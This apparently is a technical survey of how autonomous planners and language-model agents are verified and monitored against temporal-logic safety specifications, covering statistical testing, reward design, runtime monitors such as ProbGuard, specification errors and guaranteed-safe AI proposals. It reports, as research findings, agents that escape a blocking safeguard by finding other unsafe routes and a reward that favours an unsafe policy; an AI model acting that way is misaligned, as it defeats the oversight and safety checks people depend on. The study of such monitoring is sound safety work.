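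When failures are rare, it takes less work to look for a long series of runs without any. If the risk of failure were above 0.001, the probability that all N runs succeed would be below 0.999ᴺ, which drops under 0.05 at N = 2,995. So 2,995 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the risk is at most 0.001.

A planner can be safe enough and still fail this test. A planner with a true risk of 0.0005, half the permitted risk, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. A test that allows one failure requires about 4,740 runs, and engineers have to choose it before they see any results. Almost any planner will eventually pass if they keep repeating a failed test.

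*Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) uses simulation to check collision avoidance for vehicles whose exact verification is undecidable. Simulation can only support the claim that the probability of collision is low. The thesis also offers an alternative, which replaces the vehicle model with a simpler one that includes all its behaviours. If a model checker finds no collision in the simpler model, the original model has none either.

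### What simulated runs leave open

A finite simulation can be misleading when a requirement has no deadline. A robot that patrols by the corridor has probability 0 of delivering forever without a fall, but about 53% of simulated one-hour patrols contain no fall.

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use the ε-recurrence time to set how long the simulated runs have to be. This is the shortest time in which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of visiting every state twice in a set it can never leave. Judging runs of that length adds an error of at most ε to the sampling error.

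For the corridor patrol and ε = 0.01, the recurrence time is about 440 minutes. Calculating it requires the transition probabilities, which engineers often lack. If they know only that the patrol has three states and no transition probability below 0.02, they can use the general bound of Perez and colleagues, which is about 4 million minutes.

Checking for rare events takes many runs, even when the property being checked has a deadline. Supporting a claim that the risk of failure is at most one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, and the simulator can only produce failures that its designers included.

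The result applies only to the conditions of the test, as with a guarantee learned from data. Simulations on a dry floor do not show how the planner performs on a wet one, and a new version of the planner needs to be tested again.

### From a formula to a reward

Engineers can also train a planner on a temporal formula. In reinforcement learning, a learner tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more. Shao (2025) explains in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* that most methods for LTL attach rewards to the product of the environment and the formula's automaton. The learner does not need the transition probabilities, because it can update the automaton state as it acts.

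The choice of reward is difficult. For the patrol formula G F *ward* ∧ G ¬*hazard*, an obvious reward is 1 for every arrival at the ward, with a discount for each minute:

| | Always corridor | Always lift |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, discount factor 0.99 | 23.0 | 18.6 |
| Expected reward, discount factor 0.999 | 41.1 | 188.9 |
| Probability of satisfying the formula | 0 | 1 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy that never satisfies the formula earns the higher reward. It makes many quick deliveries before it falls, and discounting gives little weight to all the later deliveries it loses. The lift scores higher only if the discount factor is above about 0.993, the same threshold as for a single delivery. For smaller risks, the gap between the discount factor and 1 has to be less than about a third of the risk of a fall per attempt. A designer who does not know the risk therefore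 cannot tell which discount factor is high enough.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives both rewards and discount factors from the formula, so that the policy with the highest reward is also the most likely to satisfy it. Shao considers existing guarantees of this kind impractical because it is unclear how to choose the settings they depend on and the algorithms need too much data. Training can also stop before it finds the best policy, so engineers still have to check the finished policy.

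### Which formulas a learner can master

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, ask when a learner can guarantee a nearly optimal policy from finite data. They require a PAC guarantee, which here means that with confidence 1 − δ, the policy's probability of satisfying the LTL formula is within ε of the best possible. The amount of data needed may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

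They prove that this is possible only for formulas whose truth can always be determined within a fixed number of steps. Safe delivery within twelve minutes is such a formula, but F *ward* and G ¬*hazard* are not.

A decisive event can be too rare to observe in a planner's runs. Suppose a robot faces two unmarked doors, one leading to the ward and the other to a stairwell with no way back. Each attempt opens the chosen door with probability p. Otherwise the door stays shut and the robot can try again. A robot that always tries the ward door reaches the ward almost surely, while one that always tries the other door never does.

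Until a door opens, the robot can only guess, and it is wrong half the time. If each attempt opens a door with probability p, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so a confidence of 1 − δ takes at least ln(2δ)/ln(1 − p) attempts. This number grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of attempts is enough for every p. For 95% confidence, it is 2,302 if p is 0.001 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million.

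A deadline of twelve attempts removes the difficulty, because even the right door then opens with probability at most 12p. When p is tiny, a wrong guess barely lowers the chance of success.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on a model like the two-door example. The amount of data needed for a 90% chance of a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell from 0.1 to 0.001. Learning can still succeed in a particular building, but no finite amount of data can guarantee success without knowing more about the building.

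### Discounted formulas and added assumptions

One response is to change the objective. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) discount every temporal operator, including "next", and maximize the expected satisfaction value. Events in the distant future and small errors in the transition probabilities then have little effect on this value, which makes PAC learning possible. In the example with two doors, the formula F₀.₉ *ward* has an expected value of at most 9p, whichever door the robot tries.

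But the learner then optimizes a different requirement. With a discount of 0.9 per minute, it would choose the corridor despite the falls.

Discounting can also make the best policy more complicated. Suppose a robot should stay at the depot for a long time but also leave soon, written as G_λ *depot* ∧ F_λ ¬*depot*. The value is highest if it leaves after 7 minutes for λ = 0.9 and after 69 minutes for λ = 0.99, so the robot has to count the minutes. If a formula uses one discount factor throughout, a finite automaton can generate equivalent rewards and finite memory is enough. With different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory, and Alur and colleagues leave open how to compute it even when the transition probabilities are known.

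Perez and colleagues keep ordinary LTL and assume that the learner knows the recurrence time T of the environment. Their algorithm treats any action it hasn't tried often enough as certain to succeed, so the learner explores it. The algorithm repeatedly computes the best policy under these optimistic assumptions, follows it for T steps and updates its estimates. It stops once the policy relies only on well-tested actions. With high confidence, the result is within 6ε of the best possible probability, and the amount of data needed grows polynomially with T and the other parameters. But in a new building, knowing T requires knowing how rare the decisive events are.

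More recent work has not removed this limit. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) states that PAC guarantees for LTL still depend on such properties of the environment. It offers an asymptotic guarantee instead. The policy becomes optimal in the limit, but a user who stops training after a month still cannot tell how far it is from the best one. The paper also shows how algorithms for reaching a target carry over to LTL. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives nearly optimal bounds on the data needed for constrained tasks that recur forever, but leaves the wider class of objectives that contains LTL to future work.

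### Verdicts on an unfinished run

A monitor checks the run as it happens, so it does not need a model of the planner. At any moment, its verdict is true if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the formula, false if every continuation violates it, and open otherwise.

| Requirement | Verdict "satisfied" | Verdict "violated" |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬*hazard* | never | at the first hazard |
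| F *ward* | on arrival | never |
| (¬*hazard*) U≤12 *ward* | on arrival | on a fall before arrival, or after twelve minutes without arrival |
| G F *ward* | never | never |

A monitor can find these verdicts by progression, which rewrites the formula after each observation to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. If a robot must deliver safely within three minutes and is still at the depot after one minute, the remaining requirement is to deliver safely within two minutes. The formula becomes "false" if the robot falls on the way and "true" if it arrives safely in time.

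In *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (2009), Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz used progression on an unmanned helicopter that delivers supplies after a disaster. The system builds a sequence of logical states from sensor data and can extract some of the conditions to monitor from the plan. They tested the system in real flights and in simulations that included the helicopter's hardware.

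Recent monitors for software agents follow the same approach. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) checks agents against duties under the EU's data protection law in four case studies. It reuses existing temporal-logic tools, and its main contribution is a method for turning an agent's conversation into events that those tools can check. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), the monitor responds to a violation by pausing the agent, undoing its action or alerting a person.

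### Predicted margins and conformal prediction

A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the run and computes the robustness margin of the forecast, because a verdict of "violated" would come too late to prevent a robot from falling down stairs. Even if the forecast keeps the robot 0.2 metres farther from the stairs than required, the monitor needs an estimate of how wrong the forecast could be.

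Conformal prediction derives an error bound from past runs. Lindemann and colleagues applied it to STL monitoring in 2023. Engineers train the predictor, then record n further runs. For each run, they calculate how far the predicted margin exceeded the true one. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the bound C. On a new run, the true margin is at least the predicted margin minus C with probability at least 1 − δ.

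For 99 runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 0.15 metres, a predicted margin of 0.2 metres leaves 0.05 metres and the robot can continue, while a predicted margin of 0.1 metres triggers an alarm. The method works for any predictor and any distribution of errors, but a poor predictor leads to a large C and many alarms. For δ = 0.001, the engineers need at least 999 runs.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the recorded runs and the new one are equally likely in any order. This fails if conditions change after the recording, or if the monitor's alarms make the robot drive differently.

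Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee limits failures as a share of all runs, not just those that pass the monitor. At most 5% of all runs pass the monitor and still fail, so if only 10% of runs pass, up to half of those could fail. The bound also applies to only one prediction per run, so a monitor that predicts every minute has to divide δ among its predictions or calibrate on the largest error of each run.

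### Yes-or-no checks on language-model plans

Most of the recent studies that check language models' plans against temporal formulas test only whether a plan is valid. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate plans from the benchmark PlanBench into input for the model checker NuSMV, with an LTL formula for the goal. As a baseline, they asked the same models to judge the plans directly.

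| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with model checking | 52.06% | 95.89% |
| Plans without a result | 34.61% | 6.87% |
| Accuracy of direct judgement | 80.37% | 99.59% |

The accuracy figures for model checking leave out plans without a result. Counting those plans as errors lowers GPT-5's accuracy to about 89%. Direct judgement was more accurate for both models. Ramani and colleagues still prefer model checking because it provides a formal guarantee. However, that guarantee applies to the translation, and some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully matching the plan.

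*VeriPlan* (2025) translates plans into PRISM's language and checks them against LTL rules whose strictness the user sets. It tells the user and the language model whether the plan is valid and which rules it breaks, but does not report probabilities, which PRISM can also compute. *As You Wish* (2026) uses the model checker SPIN to check missions for farm robots against LTL formulas written by a language model. *U-Define* (2026) comes closer to measuring plan quality because users can set soft constraints as well as hard ones. It combines formal verification with evaluation by a language model, but that evaluation is not defined as exactly as a satisfaction value.

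### Markov chains learned from an agent's behaviour

The monitor in *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes each situation by a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". It learns a Markov chain over these descriptions from 30 recorded runs per task. During operation, PRISM computes the probability of G ¬*unsafe* from the current state, and the monitor intervenes if this probability is below a threshold.

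They tested it on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| warn below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent prevents most unsafe outcomes, partly because it also keeps the agent from finishing most tasks. Unsafe outcomes per completed task fall from 0.68 without a monitor to 0.25 with stops below 0.9 and 0.29 with warnings. Warnings are almost as effective by this measure, and they allow more than four times as many tasks to finish.

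Wang and Wei also tested the monitor on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. Their baseline, REDriver, predicts robustness margins. With a threshold of 0.3, the new monitor raised no false alarms, but in three of seven scenarios it warned less than a second before the violation. With a threshold of 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but it also raised an alarm on every safe run. REDriver mostly gave less advance warning, but the comparison does not include its false alarms.

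These tests give no formal guarantee for the probabilities. For the household tasks, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs, far more than 30. The chain also assumes that the current description contains everything relevant from the past. If the agent behaves differently after an earlier warning and the description does not record that warning, more runs will not correct the estimate.

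Probability estimates can also go wrong when a monitor combines several unreliable detectors. If two detectors each miss a leak of private data 1% of the time, both miss it in 0.01% of cases if their errors are independent, but in up to 1% if they fail on the same inputs. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the risk of a violation that hold however the detectors' errors are correlated. It reports a better trade-off between security and usefulness than earlier methods, but its rules are written in the database language Datalog, not temporal logic.

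The evidence for all such safeguards is still thin. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and gives seven of its nine main findings the lowest grade of certainty. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review therefore measures success by the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without ever violating the safety formula.

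## Whether the formula says what was meant

A planner can pass every check and still do the wrong thing, because verification tools check it only against the formula, which may not express what the hospital wanted. In *Specification: The Biggest Bottleneck in Formal Methods and Autonomy* (2016), Rozier describes writing good specifications as arguably the hardest obstacle to verifying autonomous systems.

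### How well people write and read temporal logic

Two researchers once heard a roboticist introduce LTL in a talk. The introduction contained a mistake, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. That incident led to the study by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*. They first had 90 students write and answer questions about LTL, then put the most revealing ones to three more groups:

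| Participants | Wrong when translating English into LTL | Wrong when translating LTL into English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

All the researchers had encountered LTL before, and 22 of them worked in formal methods. Each translated only two sentences into LTL, so the 28% figure is based on 58 answers.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without the G, the requirement G (*request* → F *grant*) becomes *request* → F *grant*, which applies only to a request in the first state. A robot that gets its first request a minute later can ignore it and still satisfy the formula. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud misread "until", taking φ U ψ for the weaker φ W ψ. They would expect (¬*hazard*) U *ward* to allow a robot to wait at the depot forever.

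Another common answer was (G *red*) U ¬*red*, for a panel with a red light. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but it is true if the light is off at the start, because the left side of "until" then need not hold.

Some wrong answers came from ambiguity in the English rather than from misunderstanding the logic. In the group of 57, 18 answers were correct for another reasonable reading, such as taking "Blue will turn on" to mean that the light must be off first.

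In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a specification rules out bad behaviour. Their 62 participants each judged 30 cases. In each case, they saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Participants could answer that every plan satisfying the specification wins, that some such plan loses, or that no plan satisfies it.

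The average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a participant who always answered "valid" could expect to score 50%.

Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but misjudged most of those that allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan. In CTL terms, that would mean they checked for a win on some run when the question was about all runs. Replacing the symbols with English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but the 13 participants who had it were as confident when wrong as when right.

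The game was new to everyone, so practice might improve these results. A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried active learning, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, with no significant difference between the groups with and without this training. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable or made similar claims, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

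Reviewers can miss the same kinds of mistakes that writers make. *Right or Wrong* (2024), which analyses how novices write software models, reports that about 15% of submissions using quantifiers or temporal operators were too permissive, compared with about 7% of submissions in simpler logics. Leaving out "always" also makes a requirement too permissive, and Siu's participants were worst at spotting overly permissive specifications.

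### Where the numbers come from

Neither Greenman's nor Siu's experiment included probability bounds, discounts or weights, so neither shows how well people understand them. A designer who uses them also has to choose their values.

At 30 deliveries a day, even a bound of 0.99 allows about 110 failures a year. If the hospital accepts one failure a year on average, the bound has to be about 0.9999. It is better to start from the number of failures than from the bound, because a manager can compare failures per year with what happens when porters carry the medicine. Starting from the robot's own performance is worse. If a designer calculates that the corridor succeeds with probability 0.978 and then sets the bound at 0.97, the bound only describes what the existing robot already does.

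The designer can get a discount factor from records of how often the ward cancels open orders, but no record shows how many minutes of delay are worth accepting to avoid a fall. The designer only needs to know whether that number is more or less than 147, the value at which the two routes are equally good.

People may still disagree. Suppose a nurse, a manager and a patient representative put the figure at 60, 100 and 600 minutes. The mean is 253, which would send the robot by the lift, while the median is 100, which would send it along the corridor. Someone therefore has to be responsible for choosing how to combine the figures.

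Ammann treats this as an open research problem in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a programme at ARIA, a British public research agency. The thesis calls for methods that let the people affected deliberate over which risks are acceptable, and for bargaining solutions that combine their preferences even when these are only partly known.

### Mission patterns and learning from examples

A catalogue of patterns saves developers from writing common formulas themselves. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi et al., 2019) derives reusable patterns from mission requirements collected from scientific publications. Its tool, PsALM, helps developers combine these patterns into complex missions. The paper leaves probability, time and user studies to future work. A later catalogue from the group, QUARTET, adds patterns for quantitative properties such as reliability and resource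 use, and translates many of them into a version of PCTL with rewards. Using a pattern can keep a developer from leaving out an "always" operator, but the developer still has to supply the bound for a quantitative property.

A user can also give examples instead of a formula. In *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024), the user supplies good and bad runs, and the tool searches for an LTL formula that is true of the good runs and false of the bad ones. The user can add constraints, such as keeping the formula as small as possible.

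Several formulas usually fit the same examples. Suppose the good runs are (depot, ward) and (depot, depot, ward), and the bad run is (depot, hazard). Then F *ward*, G ¬*hazard* and (¬*hazard*) U *ward* all accept the good runs and reject the bad one. The smallest, F *ward*, also accepts (depot, hazard, ward). Asking the user whether that run is good would separate F *ward* from the other two formulas, which reject it. Asking about a robot that waits at the depot forever would separate the other two, because G ¬*hazard* accepts that run and (¬*hazard*) U *ward* rejects it.

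*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) develops this approach. It lists larger formulas and a study with human users and wrong labels as future work. The method looks promising because people judge single runs, which is easier than judging every run a formula allows.

Another limit of demonstrations is that they end, so *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) uses a version of LTL for finite runs. In that version, G F *ward* and F G *ward* both mean that the robot is at the ward in the last state, so no set of demonstrations can show whether the robot should keep returning to the ward or go there and stay.

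### Translation by language models

Language models can translate a user's instruction directly into temporal logic, and some recent methods put a statistical guarantee on the result. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an LTL formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it queries GPT-4o ten times for the next piece and uses each answer's frequency as a measure of confidence. It keeps every answer above a threshold calibrated by conformal prediction on 200 instructions with known translations. If several answers remain, it queries DeepSeek v3 in the same way and keeps only the answers that pass the threshold for both models. If there is still more than one, the user chooses.

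With a target of 99%, 99.24% of translations were correct. The user had to help with 0.378% of steps and 4% of formulas. Without the second model, the user had to help with 36.5% of formulas.

The guarantee assumes that users always pick the right piece when it is offered, and Greenman's results cast doubt on this for non-experts. The guarantee also assumes that new instructions resemble the calibration set and that users mean the same things by them. One instruction in the dataset tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while delivering" a pass. This could mean two separate tasks, or that the delivery must come after the robot reaches street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues count only the first reading as correct, so a user who meant the second would get a formula that is scored as correct but doesn't match what they meant.

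*SCP-NL2TL* checks finished formulas and withholds the doubtful ones. It translates each formula back into English and has a language model compare the result with the instruction. It also repeats the translation from instruction to formula five times to see whether the formulas agree. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because 37.5% of the STL translations that came out the same every time were wrong.

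In the tests, GPT-5.2 had twenty worked examples in its prompt and got 48% of the translations wrong. A small model trained on the same benchmark got about 2% wrong, which suggests that many of GPT-5.2's errors concern the benchmark's conventions. With a risk budget of 10%, the method accepted 34.7% of the STL formulas and none of the LTL formulas.

Like the error bound of a predictive monitor, this budget applies to all instructions, not just the accepted ones, so up to 29% of the accepted STL formulas could be wrong. When the test instructions were easier or harder than those in the calibration set, the error rate rose to between 10.9% and 15.1%. A filter for unusual instructions brought the rate back under 10% in four of six cases.

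Better translators would reduce these errors, but 114 instructions in the benchmark have conflicting reference formulas. For those, a translator has to ask the user what they meant.

Users also need a way to check the answer. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has language models explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses, and discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Siu's participants did no better with English text than with symbols, so explanations need to be tested on users before anyone relies on them. For the ambiguous delivery, it may be more useful to show users a run in which the robot delivers the pass first and ask whether that is allowed.

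### What AI safety proposals need from a specification

Some researchers want to use formal verification to limit the harm that advanced AI could do. In its 2017 survey of the research landscape, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, called for more quantitative verification engines. PRISM is one such engine.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a general approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. For the delivery robot, these are the transition table, a formula such as P≤0.001 [F *hazard*], and a model checker.

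Ammann expects specifications to take the form of "probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries". One example limits the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system does nothing. A PCTL bound applies to one policy at a time, so checking this limit requires calculating the probability under each policy and comparing the two. The designer also has to decide what counts as harm, because a robot that does nothing is not safe if harm includes a patient going without medicine.

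Critics object that many serious harms cannot be stated this way. *Hazard* is easy to define because it refers to a place in the building. But an AI system that talks to patients could manipulate one of them, and no list of states can define when persuasion becomes manipulation. Dickson (2024) adds in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that most of the threats people worry about are too complex to model physically. Engineers can train a classifier to recognise manipulation, but a proof would then show only that the classifier rarely flags it. The classifier's mistakes would become part of the specification, adding to any errors in the world model.

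One reply is that verification is still valuable in narrower domains, where engineers can define the harm. Ammann points to an earlier American programme, HACMS, whose verified software components withstood sustained attacks by test teams on real systems, including a helicopter. This is good evidence that verification works for software, where a specification can refer to exact program states. It does not address the critics' objection about general-purpose AI systems, whose users may ask for almost anything.

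In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) narrow the claim in another way, by verifying the choices an agent makes given its beliefs rather than the effects of those choices on the world. They could prove that the delivery robot never enters the corridor while it believes the floor is wet. The proof needs no model of the floor because it covers every belief the robot might have. Like any belief requirement, it does not show whether the floor is actually dry.

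ARIA's programme has moved towards narrower domains. In its original thesis, from early 2024, ARIA aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". In November 2025, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that ARIA had dropped plans to fund specialised AI systems for the work, because general models were improving faster than expected. The £18 million went to verification tools instead. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and makes cybersecurity the first application. Its leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. Energy grids and other physical systems are to follow as the tools mature, and the programme ends in late 2027.

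Ammann expects AI agents to write most of the proofs while people focus on auditing the specifications and assumptions. Siu's participants did a simple version of that audit and often approved specifications that allowed their team to lose. The programme therefore plans tools that show auditors edge cases and counterexamples, so that they do not have to find such failures themselves.
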